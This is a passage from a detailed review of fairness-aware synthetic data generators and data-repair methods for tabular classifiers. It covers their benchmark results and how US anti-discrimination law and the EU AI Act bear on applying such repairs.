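Leaf B offers a much better exchange, so the algorithm chooses it first, and continues with other leaves until the gap between the labels is gone. It does not simply give everyone in a chosen leaf the new label. If p is the leaf's share of high earners, the new share is

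(1 − w)p + w(1 − p)

where w is a strength between 0 and 1. At full strength, the share in leaf B changes from 55% to 45%.

In this made-up example, the algorithm counts 12 points of progress for leaf B, but the outcomes it generates there close only 1.2 points of the gap, because only a tenth of the people in the leaf change on balance. It favours leaves near 50%, where changing outcomes loses little accuracy, but those leaves change least. In an example in the paper, a leaf moves from 80% to 0% at full strength, which contradicts the formula, so the software may behave differently. If it does follow the formula, this mismatch between counted and actual progress would help explain why the method stops well short of parity.

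Because TabularARGN and TabFairGDT adjust only the outcome, their fairness should carry over to real people better than FairGAN's. But the features reveal S as clearly as before, so the repair offers no protection if someone uses records repaired for income to predict occupation instead.

### A benchmark on six datasets

In 2025, Panagiotou and colleagues compared TabFairGDT with five other methods, setting all six to their strongest fairness settings. They trained each method on two-thirds of a dataset, then used its output to train LightGBM, a gradient-boosting classifier made of many small decision trees. They tested the classifier on the remaining real records and repeated this for three different splits.

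S was marital status in the bank data and sex in the other five datasets. The comparison also included CuTS, a neural generator that users can tune for various goals, and PreFair, which combines differential privacy with causal restrictions. FSMOTE adds records to under-represented groups by interpolating between similar real people. Each cell gives the AUC, then the size of the risk difference. A dash means the paper gives no risk difference because the classifier had failed.

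| Training data | Adult | Dutch census | Bank | KDD Census | Utah | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.926, 0.178 | 0.896, 0.188 | 0.931, 0.038 | 0.948, 0.046 | 0.889, 0.196 | 0.857, 0.111 |
| TabFairGDT | 0.906, 0.078 | 0.873, 0.062 | 0.919, 0.025 | 0.935, 0.020 | 0.870, 0.128 | 0.844, 0.066 |
| TabularARGN | 0.901, 0.071 | 0.887, 0.144 | 0.911, 0.019 | 0.934, 0.035 | 0.874, 0.136 | 0.838, 0.038 |
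| TabFairGAN | 0.830, 0.043 | 0.883, 0.163 | 0.716, 0.071 | 0.827, 0.181 | 0.840, 0.086 | 0.822, 0.025 |
| CuTS | 0.905, 0.145 | 0.500, – | 0.896, 0.016 | 0.925, 0.008 | 0.845, 0.148 | 0.733, 0.069 |
| FSMOTE | 0.919, 0.225 | 0.893, 0.153 | 0.919, 0.051 | 0.937, 0.060 | 0.885, 0.150 | 0.851, 0.076 |
| PreFair | 0.760, 0.057 | 0.804, 0.105 | 0.511, – | 0.613, – | 0.729, 0.032 | 0.715, 0.033 |

Only TabFairGDT and TabularARGN reduced the gap on all six datasets without a large loss of AUC. The two are close, although Panagiotou and colleagues, who built TabFairGDT, call it the best method. Each has the smaller gap on three datasets. On average, TabFairGDT reduced the gap by 48% and TabularARGN by 42%, and both lost about 1.9% of the AUC. Most of TabFairGDT's lead comes from the Dutch census, which has only categorical columns.

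TabFairGAN is much less reliable. It had the smallest gap of all on Adult and Alabama, but on KDD Census it raised the gap from 0.046 to 0.181. Panagiotou and colleagues note that it failed on the two datasets with the rarest favourable outcomes, KDD Census and the bank data. The missing absolute value in its penalty may have contributed. If the generator overshot parity and began to favour women, the table would also show a large gap.

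The paper's averages are unfair to TabFairGAN. Panagiotou and colleagues say they leave out datasets on which a method failed, and they did this for FSMOTE, whose average covers only the three datasets where it helped. But TabFairGAN's average, a 26% *increase* in the gap, includes both of its failures. Without them, its average would be a 56% reduction in the gap and a 5% loss of AUC. Averages that leave out failures are a poor measure of reliability, so the results for individual datasets are a better guide.

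Even the best methods would often fail the four-fifths rule. With TabFairGDT's gap of 0.078 on Adult, the classifier would have to select at least 39% of men for the ratio to reach 0.8, although only 31% of men are high earners. Even with its smaller gap of 0.020 on KDD Census, the classifier would have to select at least 10% of men, although only about 6% of people in that dataset are high earners.

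TabFairGDT is also the fastest method. For 10,000 records with ten columns, it took one second on an ordinary processor, while TabularARGN took 11 seconds, TabFairGAN 72 seconds and CuTS almost 15 minutes. TabFairGDT's records were also the hardest to tell from real ones. A classifier trained to spot generated records had an AUC of 0.54 on TabFairGDT's, 0.60 on TabularARGN's and 0.83 on TabFairGAN's.

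### Male wives and female husbands

Panagiotou and colleagues found no male wives or female husbands in the real Adult data, but all the neural generators they tested produced some, as did PreFair. A generator that makes every feature independent of sex can hardly avoid this, because independence requires the same share of husbands among women as among men. The generator must either create female husbands or produce no husbands.

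TabFairGAN and TabularARGN produce such records too, although they constrain only the outcome. Panagiotou and colleagues suspect that TabularARGN does so because it learns the columns in random order. TabFairGAN generates sex along with everything else, so it can lower its penalty by changing the sex on a high earner's record without changing the income. Relabelling a high-earning husband as female brings the groups' incomes closer together, but a classifier still learns that husbands earn more. This may be one reason TabFairGAN's records look fairer than the classifiers trained on them.

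TabFairGDT avoids the problem by generating sex after relationship. If a leaf contains only husbands, all the real people in it are men, so every synthetic record that reaches it is assigned male. FSMOTE avoids the problem by generating records close to those of real people.

A few impossible records may do little harm if the data is used only to train an income classifier, and they may weaken proxies. They matter more when people will read the data or use it for other purposes. Panagiotou and colleagues give the example of medicine, where a fair generator should not invent pregnant men or women with testicular cancer.

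### Groups that generators reproduce less faithfully

A generator can also put a group at a disadvantage without any fairness aim. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, examined whether generators reproduce some groups less accurately than others. They use "disparate impact" in a different sense from discrimination law. For each group, they measure how much usefulness is lost by replacing real data with synthetic data:

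loss for a group = usefulness of real data − usefulness of synthetic data

A generator has no disparate impact in this sense if any two groups' losses in usefulness differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Usefulness can mean, for example, a classifier's accuracy for a group or how closely the group's synthetic records match its real ones.

Andrey and colleagues chose this definition because they assume that the real data are sound and that a generator should reproduce them. A perfect copy of Adult would pass their test, even though its ratio of favourable outcomes is only 0.36. FairGAN could equalise the outcomes and still reproduce women's data much less accurately than men's. Users who care about both unequal outcomes and unequal accuracy have to test for each.

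They identify three causes. A generator may be too simple to capture the more complicated relationships within one group. A small group provides fewer records to learn from. The noise that protects privacy distorts small counts more than large ones. In experiments with artificial data, the effects of the first two causes added up when both applied to the same group.

They then tested several generators on about 490,000 American census records, in which white people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one. The table shows the average total variation distance between real and synthetic data for pairs of columns, in percentage points and without privacy noise. MST allows only a simple network of links between columns, while AIM allows more complex ones.

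| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, one model per group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| AIM, one model for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, one model per group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Some of the difference would appear even with a perfect generator, because small samples vary more by chance. But most of it is not due to chance, since training a separate model for each group cut the distances for Black people by more than half with the same number of records.

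Separate models lost much of their advantage under strong privacy protection, since each model had to learn from fewer records with the same amount of noise. They could also make classifiers worse. When Andrey and colleagues trained an income classifier on MST's records instead of real ones, its AUC for Black men fell by 8 points with one shared model and by 16 with separate models. Closeness to the real data is therefore a poor substitute for testing the classifier on each group.

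All of these generators estimate explicit links between columns. The study did not include GANs, but small groups probably cause similar problems for them, because a discriminator that sees few records from a group has little basis for correcting the generator's mistakes about it.

### Matching the generator to the task

TabFairGDT and TabularARGN are the best-supported choices when others will use the data to predict one known outcome. DECAF is more suitable if some effects of S are legitimate and the user can justify a causal graph. If recipients may predict outcomes that nobody has chosen yet, adjusting one outcome is not enough, and none of these generators has been shown to hide S well enough in the features.

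| Generator | What the user must supply | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairGAN+ | S and Y | features, outcomes and its own classifier | when recipients train a different classifier, which has no demonstrated protection |
| Fairness GAN | images with S and Y | mainly the outcome rate | when accuracy matters, or the images must not reveal S |
| CFGAN | a causal graph and the routes to remove | chosen effects of S on Y | when the graph is wrong or the data cannot identify the effects |
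| DECAF and its successors | a causal graph (except marginals-based versions) and the acceptable features | which columns can influence Y | when most useful features depend on S, so strict cuts leave little to learn |
| TabFairGAN | S, Y, a fairness weight and the length of each phase | the gap in generated outcomes | when favourable outcomes are rare or strong proxies remain |
| TabularARGN | S and Y | outcome probabilities for all records | when recipients predict a different outcome, or categories lose too much detail |
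| TabFairGDT | S and Y, each with two values | outcomes in selected leaves | when recipients predict a different outcome or need full parity |

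## Applying a repair to new people, and what the law allows

A classifier trained on repaired features also needs repaired features when it makes decisions. In the SAT example, a college that trains on repaired scores learns a cut-off of about 525, which selects 25% of women and 25% of men. If it applies that cut-off to the raw scores of new applicants, it admits 60% of the women and 0.6% of the men. The ratio of the men's admission rate to the women's is then about 0.01, so the repair has done almost nothing to reduce the disparity.

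The college therefore has to repair every new applicant's score, which means it must know each applicant's group. Asking creates an incentive to lie. A woman with 500 points who reports her sex truthfully gets a repaired score of 437.5 and is rejected. If she claims to be a man, her repaired score is 625 and she is admitted. The college also needs a rule for applicants who decline to answer, and the remover does not provide one.

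FairGAN and its successors avoid this problem because they change only the classifier's training data, so a bank can apply the classifier to people's real features without asking their sex. But a classifier that is fair on synthetic data may not be fair on real people.

### Storing a repair for later records

The transport plans described so far match particular people with one another, so they contain no entry for someone who applies later. In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) store plans that match feature values instead of people. They learn the repair from a small research dataset in which everyone's S is known, then apply it to a much larger archive. Their example is a company with many job applicants, a few of whom stated their religion and gender in a voluntary survey.

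1. Split the research data by an attribute that may legitimately affect the outcome, such as whether a person went to college.
2. For each feature, place evenly spaced points across its range and estimate how common each point is among women and among men.
3. Find the distribution halfway between the two, and compute a transport plan from each group to it.
4. Store the plans, one for each combination of feature, group and education level.

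To repair a new record, the method finds the stored points on either side of the person's value and picks one at random, with the nearer point more likely to be chosen. If there are points at 40 and 44 hours, a woman who works 43 hours has a three-quarters chance of getting the point at 44. The method then draws her new value at random from the plan's destinations for that point. Two women with identical records can therefore receive different values, as they can under random repair. The amount of computation needed for a plan depends on the number of points, not the number of people, so the archive can be any size.

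The researchers tested this on Adult with 10,000 research records, 35,222 archive records and 250 points per feature. They repaired age and weekly hours, the only features they used. The table shows how much women's and men's distributions differed within education levels, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over both directions. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical. Geometric repair has no archive results because it cannot handle new records.

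| Feature | Records | Before repair | Stored plans | Geometric repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | research | 2.700 | 0.532 | 2.126 |
| Weekly hours | archive | 1.311 | 0.367 | – |
| Age | research | 1.108 | 0.339 | 0.195 |
| Age | archive | 0.546 | 0.310 | – |

In the archive, the dependence on sex fell by 72% for the hours variable but only by 43% for age. Geometric repair had surprisingly little effect on hours, possibly because many values are tied at 40. The newer method breaks these ties with random draws.

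The experiment covered only the features and did not include training a classifier, so it produced no selection rates. Because the method repairs one feature at a time, the features might still reveal sex in combination. Langbridge and colleagues acknowledge that, to keep the plans small, they neglect the relationships between features.

### When the population changes

Stored plans work only if new people come from the same population as the research data. In the SAT example, suppose the women's mean falls from 550 to 500 after the college has stored its repair. Women still score 100 points more than men on average, but the stored repair now gives the average woman 437.5 points and the average man 475. With the cut-off at 525, the college admits 12% of women and 25% of men, a ratio of 0.48. A repair designed to equalise the groups has therefore created a large gap against women, whose original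 scores are higher on average.

Langbridge and colleagues suspect a change of this kind in their own data, because before any repair the difference between the sexes was only half as large in the archive as in the research sample. But all the Adult records come from the same census. If the researchers split them at random, the population cannot have changed, and the smaller difference may be an estimation error, since estimates of this divergence are less reliable in smaller samples. Anyone who uses a stored repair should regularly compare the groups' repaired distributions among recent applicants and compute new plans when they diverge.

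### Parity within levels of education

Repairing within education levels makes the features of female and male graduates alike, and does the same for non-graduates. The two groups still differ overall unless the same share of each has a degree. Suppose 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group have degrees, and a lender approves half of the graduates and a fifth of everyone else. The approval rates are then 38% and 29%, a ratio of 0.76. This is below four-fifths even though the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each education level.

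Langbridge and colleagues accept this. They regard unequal access to education as a social problem that data repair should not try to correct, and aim only to remove differences between people with the same education. The distinction hardly matters for sex in the Adult dataset, since about 56% of the women and 54% of the men went beyond high school. It matters more for race, because non-white people in the dataset have less education on average.

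An employer who treats education as legitimate, repairs data within education levels and then favours graduates could repeat the violation in *Griggs*, where the employer unlawfully required a high school diploma. Education needs the same justification as any other hiring criterion.

### Small groups and gaps in the data

A plan learned from only a few dozen members of a group will work badly on later members. In their other 2024 paper, Langbridge and colleagues deal with this by collecting labelled records from each combination of sex and education until one more record barely changes that subgroup's estimated distribution. The number of records collected then depends on how complicated the subgroup's distribution is, not on how common the subgroup is. In simulations, the quality of the repair stayed about the same even when one education level made up only 2.5% of the population.

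On Adult records outside the research sample, this method cut the dependence on sex to 14% of its original level for age, 21% for capital gain and 30% for capital loss, where geometric repair had increased it. On simulated data, it left less dependence than the earlier stored plans but distorted the features more, with a damage score of 0.43 compared with 0.33. Collecting enough records can also be slow. If a subgroup makes up one in 80 applicants and the rule requires 500 of its members, a company has to ask roughly 40,000 people for their S, unless it can recruit from that subgroup directly.

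De-Diego and colleagues instead interpolate between the records already repaired. Their method first gives each new person the repaired values of a suitable member of the same group in the original data. This divides the space of possible records into cells, so two nearly identical people on either side of a border can receive very different repaired values. A second step smooths the borders so that similar people receive similar values, while everyone in the original data keeps exactly the same repaired values. The method uses no randomness, and it preserves cyclical monotonicity, the weak form of ordering that optimal transport guarantees.

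The smoothing takes more computation, and the researchers suggest leaving it out where data are plentiful. On German credit, with age as S, they repaired a single feature, the amount of credit requested, and smoothed only above $6,000, where there were few records. Accuracy hardly changed, and the disparate impact ratio improved markedly for at least one of the three classifiers they tried. This is modest support for the method, because with a single feature a user could look up a new person's rank in the stored data, as MATLAB's version of the remover allows. The experiment therefore does not show what the more elaborate method adds. The researchers also tried it on three features at once, but only with simulated data, and they judged the result by eye. They also assume that the population does not change.

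### Repairing one group's inputs to a finished classifier

A hospital that buys a model from a vendor may have no access to the training data and no way to retrain the model. *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) describes a method that leaves such a classifier unchanged and changes only the features of the group it treats less favourably.

1. Run the classifier on local records for which S and Y are known.
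2. Give more weight to those members of the disadvantaged group whose greater presence would shrink the gap, and less to the others. If the aim is parity, these are the people the classifier favours.
3. Repeat until the gap stops shrinking. The weighted records describe a hypothetical version of the group that the classifier would treat equally.
4. Compute a transport plan from the group's real records to the weighted ones, and use it to alter each new member's features before they reach the classifier.

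In the last step, the plan gives each person in one group one or more possible destinations, and the method picks one at random. Members of the other group keep their features.

On Adult, a logistic regression predicted a high income for 30.4% of men and 12.6% of women in the held-out records. The repair raised the women's rate to 31.2%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rose from 0.41 to 1.03. Wang and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as minor, but the AUC for women fell from 0.895 to 0.758. It fell only to 0.880 when they instead aimed to equalise the share of high earners that the classifier missed. That share fell from 63.9% to 48.3% for women, almost the same as for men. On COMPAS, the same kind of repair reduced a gap of 13.7 percentage points only to 8.8.

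The method works by giving the classifier false information about people. In the hypothetical group used for parity on Adult, the share of women who are married rises from 18% to 39%, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rises from 6% to 13%. The classifier would thus base its predictions for some women on degrees they do not have. A user can discourage particular changes by penalizing them heavily in the transport plan, but that leaves fewer ways to close the gap.

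Giving the disadvantaged group the other group's distribution of features achieves parity if the classifier does not use S. But it can widen the gap in error rates, because the same features may predict different outcomes in the two groups. In an artificial example in the paper, this substitution widened the gap in the rate of wrongly favourable predictions from 25 percentage points to 44. If even the best hypothetical distribution leaves a gap, the relationship between features and outcomes must differ between the groups, and changing features alone cannot close the gap.

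Wang and colleagues point out that members of the disadvantaged group gain on average by disclosing S, which is better than the remover's incentive to hide it. But people outside the group would gain by claiming to belong to it. The random step is also awkward for loans, because a rejected applicant could reapply in the hope of a better draw. Wang and colleagues recommend the method only where treating groups differently is legal and ethical, and give medicine and the use of age in American credit scoring as examples.

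### Adjusting scores by group

Whether a repair is legal in the United States depends heavily on what happens at the moment of decision.

| Approach | Whose S the user needs for decisions | Whose features change |
|---|---|---|
| Remover, stored plans or smooth interpolation | everyone's | everyone's |
| Wang and colleagues | everyone's, to identify the disadvantaged group | the disadvantaged group's |
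| FairGAN, TabFairGDT and similar generators | nobody's | nobody's |

In employment, the most direct obstacle to applying a repair is section 703(l) in the EEOC's text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. Under this section, an employer selecting people for jobs or promotions may not adjust test scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

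Congress added this ban in 1991 to stop race norming. Public employment services had been converting job seekers' scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery into percentiles within each person's own racial group. A fully repaired score depends only on that within-group percentile, so the remover ranks applicants exactly as race norming did. An employer who repaired applicants' test scores by race would almost certainly break this law. Partial repair would not help, because the ban has no exception for small adjustments. A good business reason would not help either, because Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

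The ban covers only tests used in hiring and promotion, so other laws apply to lenders, colleges and courts. It is unclear what counts as a test. Weekly hours are not a test result in the ordinary sense, but a classifier's score for ranking applicants might be. The ban has not ended every adjustment by group, since some employers, particularly police forces, use different cut-offs for men and women in physical tests. Even where the ban does not apply, a separate provision makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in an employment practice. Changing a person's features because of their race seems hard to reconcile with that provision.

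### Ricci v. DeStefano

An employer might reply that it repairs scores only to avoid liability for disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that an employer can intentionally treat people differently for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable, so a sincere fear of being sued is not enough.

New Haven had good statistical grounds for concern. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and the same share of Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, 58.1% of white, 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. Across the two exams, the Black and Hispanic pass rates were between 0.34 and 0.59 times the white rate. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white.

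The Court agreed that these gaps were significant but held that a statistical disparity alone is "far from a strong basis in evidence". The city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The Court found no strong evidence of either. The firm that designed the exams had interviewed officers and observed them at work, and the city had never asked for the firm's report on the exams' validity.

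One alternative the city proposed, changing the weights of the two exams, resembles tuning a model. The written exam counted for 60% of the total score and the oral exam for 40%. With weights of 30% and 70%, the city could have considered three Black candidates for the posts then vacant. The Court saw no evidence that the new weights were equally valid, and added that changing the weights could well have violated the ban on altering scores by race. An employer would be in much the same position as New Haven if it already had the applicants' results and raised the repair level until enough members of one group passed.

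### Repairing the training data instead

The opinion also contains the best argument for repairing training data. The Supreme Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, whatever their race. But the employer may not set its criteria, let people compete and then discard the results because of race.

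Training a classifier on repaired or generated records looks more like designing a test than rescoring one. The employer does it before anyone applies, so it doesn't change the results of a test that applicants have already prepared for. The classifier then applies the same rule to everyone, so two applicants with the same features get the same result whatever their race.

The analogy has weaknesses. The Court was describing an effort to give everyone a fair opportunity, whereas these methods aim at equal results. In the same opinion, the Court warned against pressure to adopt quotas and left open whether the Constitution permits race-conscious measures of this kind. The argument also supports only methods that don't alter new applicants' data, such as TabFairGDT and FairGAN. It doesn't support the remover, because a model trained on the remover's output works as intended only if someone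 repairs each applicant's features by group.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, argue that methods that use S in training but not in decisions still treat groups differently, in a hidden way. In their example, an employer hires on work experience, and women have less of it on average. A model trained to close the hiring gap, but not given S when it makes decisions, gives higher scores to applicants with long hair because hair length predicts sex. Women gain as a group, but women with short hair lose and men with long hair benefit. Openly using a separate cut-off for each group would avoid this and lose less accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

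The objection is strong on ethical grounds, and it applies to any generator that closes the gap by rewarding a proxy. It applies less to data in which proxies stop predicting the outcome, since using them would not improve the model's predictions. But it is poor legal advice for American employers, because section 703(l) forbids separate test cut-offs for different groups. The law may therefore push employers towards a method that is less accurate and harder to explain.

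A repaired model could also help someone who sues. Title VII makes an employer liable if it refuses to adopt an alternative practice that has less disparate impact and serves its needs. If a model trained on repaired data selects equally good employees with a smaller gap between groups, a rejected applicant could offer it as that alternative. The outcome would probably depend on accuracy, since *Ricci* requires the alternative to be equally valid, and nearly every repair in the experiments described so far reduced accuracy somewhat. The applicant could answer, as Feldman and colleagues might, that accuracy in predicting biased records is the wrong measure of validity.

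### Why the four-fifths rule is not the legal test

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*, criticise computer scientists for giving one part of discrimination law the name of the whole. Fairness software often reports the ratio of selection rates as "disparate impact", with 0.8 as the boundary between fair and unfair, but the law contains no such boundary. The figure comes from the 1978 guidelines (*29 CFR Part 1607*, 2016), and the Supreme Court has treated the figure as a rule of thumb.

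Under section 703(k) of Title VII, a disparate impact case can have three stages:

1. The person who sues identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person who sues can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative practice with less impact.

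The ratio is relevant only to the first stage, and even there it does not identify the practice responsible. The ratio of 0.36 in the Adult dataset describes incomes across the whole economy and could not support a case against anyone. New Haven's exams failed the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, yet the Court found that the city had broken the law by discarding the results. A company that repairs its data only because a program calculates a ratio of 0.75 could make a similar mistake.

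### American policy in late 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate impact liability. In April 2025, an executive order by President Trump made it national policy to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. Several agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July, the Education Department decided to treat school policies that harm one group more than others as discrimination only if the harm is intentional, according to ABC News's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) describes a retreat at the Federal Trade Commission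 in August.

For employers, the most important step was an opinion released on 9 June 2026 by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office objects that the EEOC's guidelines base liability on effects alone and push employers to make decisions based on race. It would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

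The opinion would also make cases much harder for plaintiffs to win. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office also presumes that aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job, which *Griggs* required the employer to prove. The EEOC has sent its proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

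None of this repeals section 703(k), which Congress added to Title VII in 1991 to write disparate impact into the statute. An opinion by government lawyers does not bind the courts, so workers and applicants can still sue, and some states have disparate impact laws of their own. But a federal agency is now less likely to pursue an employer over a low ratio, and the Justice Department's reasoning suggests that it would be suspicious of an employer who changed applicants' scores by race to raise that ratio.

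### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European companies must first get permission to use S. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Langbridge and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows for collecting sensitive data to correct bias.

The exception, in Article 10(5) of the Act as adopted in 2024, is narrow. It allows providers of high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, to process special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

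These conditions suit a repair done once, during training, because a provider could use data on ethnic origin to repair the training records and then delete that data. They suit repair at decision time poorly, because it needs every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the system is in use. The permission also covers the company that develops a system but not a bank that only uses it, even though the bank deals with the applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to companies that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, so whether it covers a bank depends on which version is in force.

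An organisation that is allowed to process someone's ethnic origin may still not be allowed to treat them differently because of it. A bank that lawfully collected this information and then lowered some applicants' scores because of their ethnic group would still have to defend itself under European discrimination law.

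## Comparing the results with other fairness methods

The remover and the generators compete with much simpler methods, and several teams of researchers have compared them on the same data. The simplest rival is probably reweighting, which keeps every record as it is and changes how much it counts in training. Kamiran and Calders proposed it in 2012, with the formula

weight = P(S) × P(Y) / P(S and Y)

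Reweighing gives each person a weight equal to the share of people who would have their combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. Among the complete records in Adult, 24.8% of people are high earners. At that rate, about 3,640 of the 14,695 women would be high earners, but only about 1,670 are, so each high-earning woman gets a weight of 2.18. High-earning men get 0.79, low-earning women 0.85 and low-earning men 1.09. In the weighted data, sex and income are unrelated. A classifier trained on this data may still favour men because the other features reveal sex, but it can be used without knowing an applicant's sex.

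Learned fair representations (LFR), a method from 2013, replaces the features with new numbers chosen to preserve information about the outcome while hiding S. A classifier trained on these numbers can classify new applicants only after their records are converted the same way.

Group thresholds leave the data unchanged. The user trains an ordinary classifier that scores each person, then sets a different cut-off for each group. In the SAT example, a college could admit women with more than 617 points and men with more than 434. It would admit the same people by repairing every score and applying a single cut-off of 525. Full repair is therefore equivalent to setting group thresholds when there is only one feature, but the two methods usually select different people when there are several. Both methods require each person's S at decision time.

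### What happens to the test records

Researchers who benchmark the remover have to decide whether to repair the test records as well as the training records. This choice can determine the result, as it did for the college that applied its new cut-off to raw scores. MathWorks tells users of its version that they must transform the test data, because the predictions are otherwise inaccurate.

Applying the same repair to training and test data is awkward in AIF360, the toolkit behind two of the benchmarks below. Its remover computes a new repair for each set of records. According to a note in the code, test data therefore get the same repair as training data only if each group's features have the same distribution in both. Repairing the test records as a batch also makes the groups match within that batch, which gives the remover an advantage it would not have if applicants arrived one at a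 time.

In earlier comparisons, Del Barrio and colleagues repaired only the test records, while Rajabi and Garibay apparently repaired only the training records when they compared the remover with TabFairGAN. Their figures for the remover therefore measure different things.

### Ten splits of the same data

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared the remover with three methods that change the training procedure. One adds a penalty for unfairness to a logistic regression, another limits how strongly decisions may vary with S, and the third trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group. They used the Ricci, Adult and German credit datasets and two versions of the Florida re-arrest data. Three of the researchers had helped create the remover, so the test was not fully independent.

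The researchers randomly split each dataset ten times, using two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. They ran the remover at full repair, and also tried repair levels in steps of 0.05 to find the best one for accuracy or for the disparate impact ratio. The paper does not state whether the remover repaired the test records.

No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. More importantly, each method's results changed so much from one split of the data to the next that almost any of them could have looked best on a single split. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the method that limits how decisions vary with S seemed to offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy. But its disparate impact ratio varied so much that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice.

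Data preparation also affected accuracy. A support vector machine trained on the repaired data was consistently more accurate when the researchers had merged all non-privileged groups into one. They suspect that the repair preserves more information when the groups are larger. But a repair that treats all non-white people as one group can leave large differences among them.

They also converted unordered categories into yes-or-no columns so that every method could use them. This probably put the remover at a disadvantage, because its formula handles tied values badly and yes-or-no columns contain only tied values.

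### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger comparison of 17 methods on five datasets, counting different settings of the same algorithm as separate methods. Three of the datasets have two protected attributes each, which makes eight tasks. For each task, they trained seven kinds of model and repeated the experiment on 50 random splits, with 70% of the records used for training. They used AIF360's disparate impact remover and, like Friedler and colleagues, do not say whether they applied it to the test records.

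A method can reduce the gap between groups just by making a classifier worse, so Chen and colleagues compared every method with a deliberately crude baseline, which overwrites a random share of the original classifier's predictions with the most common outcome. On Adult, overwriting every prediction would give a risk difference of 0 and an accuracy of 75%. A method achieves a "good trade-off" only if it is more accurate than the baseline at the same level of fairness.

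FairGAN's original result on Adult passes this test, although neither paper reports the calculation. Reducing the linear support vector machine's risk difference from 0.178 to FairGAN's 0.046 would require overwriting about 74% of its predictions. Its accuracy would then be about 78%, compared with 82.2% for FairGAN.

The table gives each method's average rank among the 17, where 1 is best. The last column shows how often a method had the best trade-off, including ties. Fairway, a method from software engineering, removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together.

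| Method | Accuracy | Risk difference | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in error rates | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact remover | 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 27% |
| Reweighting | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 13% |
| LFR | 14 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 10% |
| Equalized-odds adjustment of predictions | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4% |
| Fairway | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 30% |

The remover ranked second for the best trade-off, but its success depended heavily on the task. It had the best or joint best result in 50% of comparisons for sex on COMPAS and 46% for race on Adult, but in only 11% for sex on Adult and in none on the bank data.

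Reweighting was rarely the best method but was the most dependable. In 77% of runs it either beat the crude method or improved both accuracy and fairness. It made both worse in 12% of runs, compared with 25% across all the methods. For someone who has to choose a method before seeing any results, this dependability seems to matter more than the remover's larger number of wins.

Chen and colleagues credit the remover's high rank for accuracy to its preserving people's order within each group. Its middling rank for the risk difference suggests that it may instead have ranked high because it often changed the predictions very little. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how Chen and colleagues treated the test records.

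### Fairness methods on private synthetic data

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, asked which fairness methods still work when the training data are synthetic and differentially private. They first used AIM, the marginals-based generator that Andrey and colleagues also tested, to produce private synthetic records. They then applied eight fairness methods from AIF360:

| Stage | Methods |
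|---|---|
| Before training | remover, reweighting, LFR |
| During training | exponentiated gradient, grid search |
| After training | reject option, equalized odds, calibrated equalized odds |

The researchers used Adult, COMPAS, census records from Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. They tried 12 strengths of privacy protection, three kinds of classifier and 20 random seeds. At the strictest privacy setting, changing one person's record could multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.05. They generated synthetic records from 60% of each dataset, used 20% to adjust the methods that act after training, and tested everything on the remaining 20% of real records. They do not state in the main text whether the remover repaired those test records.

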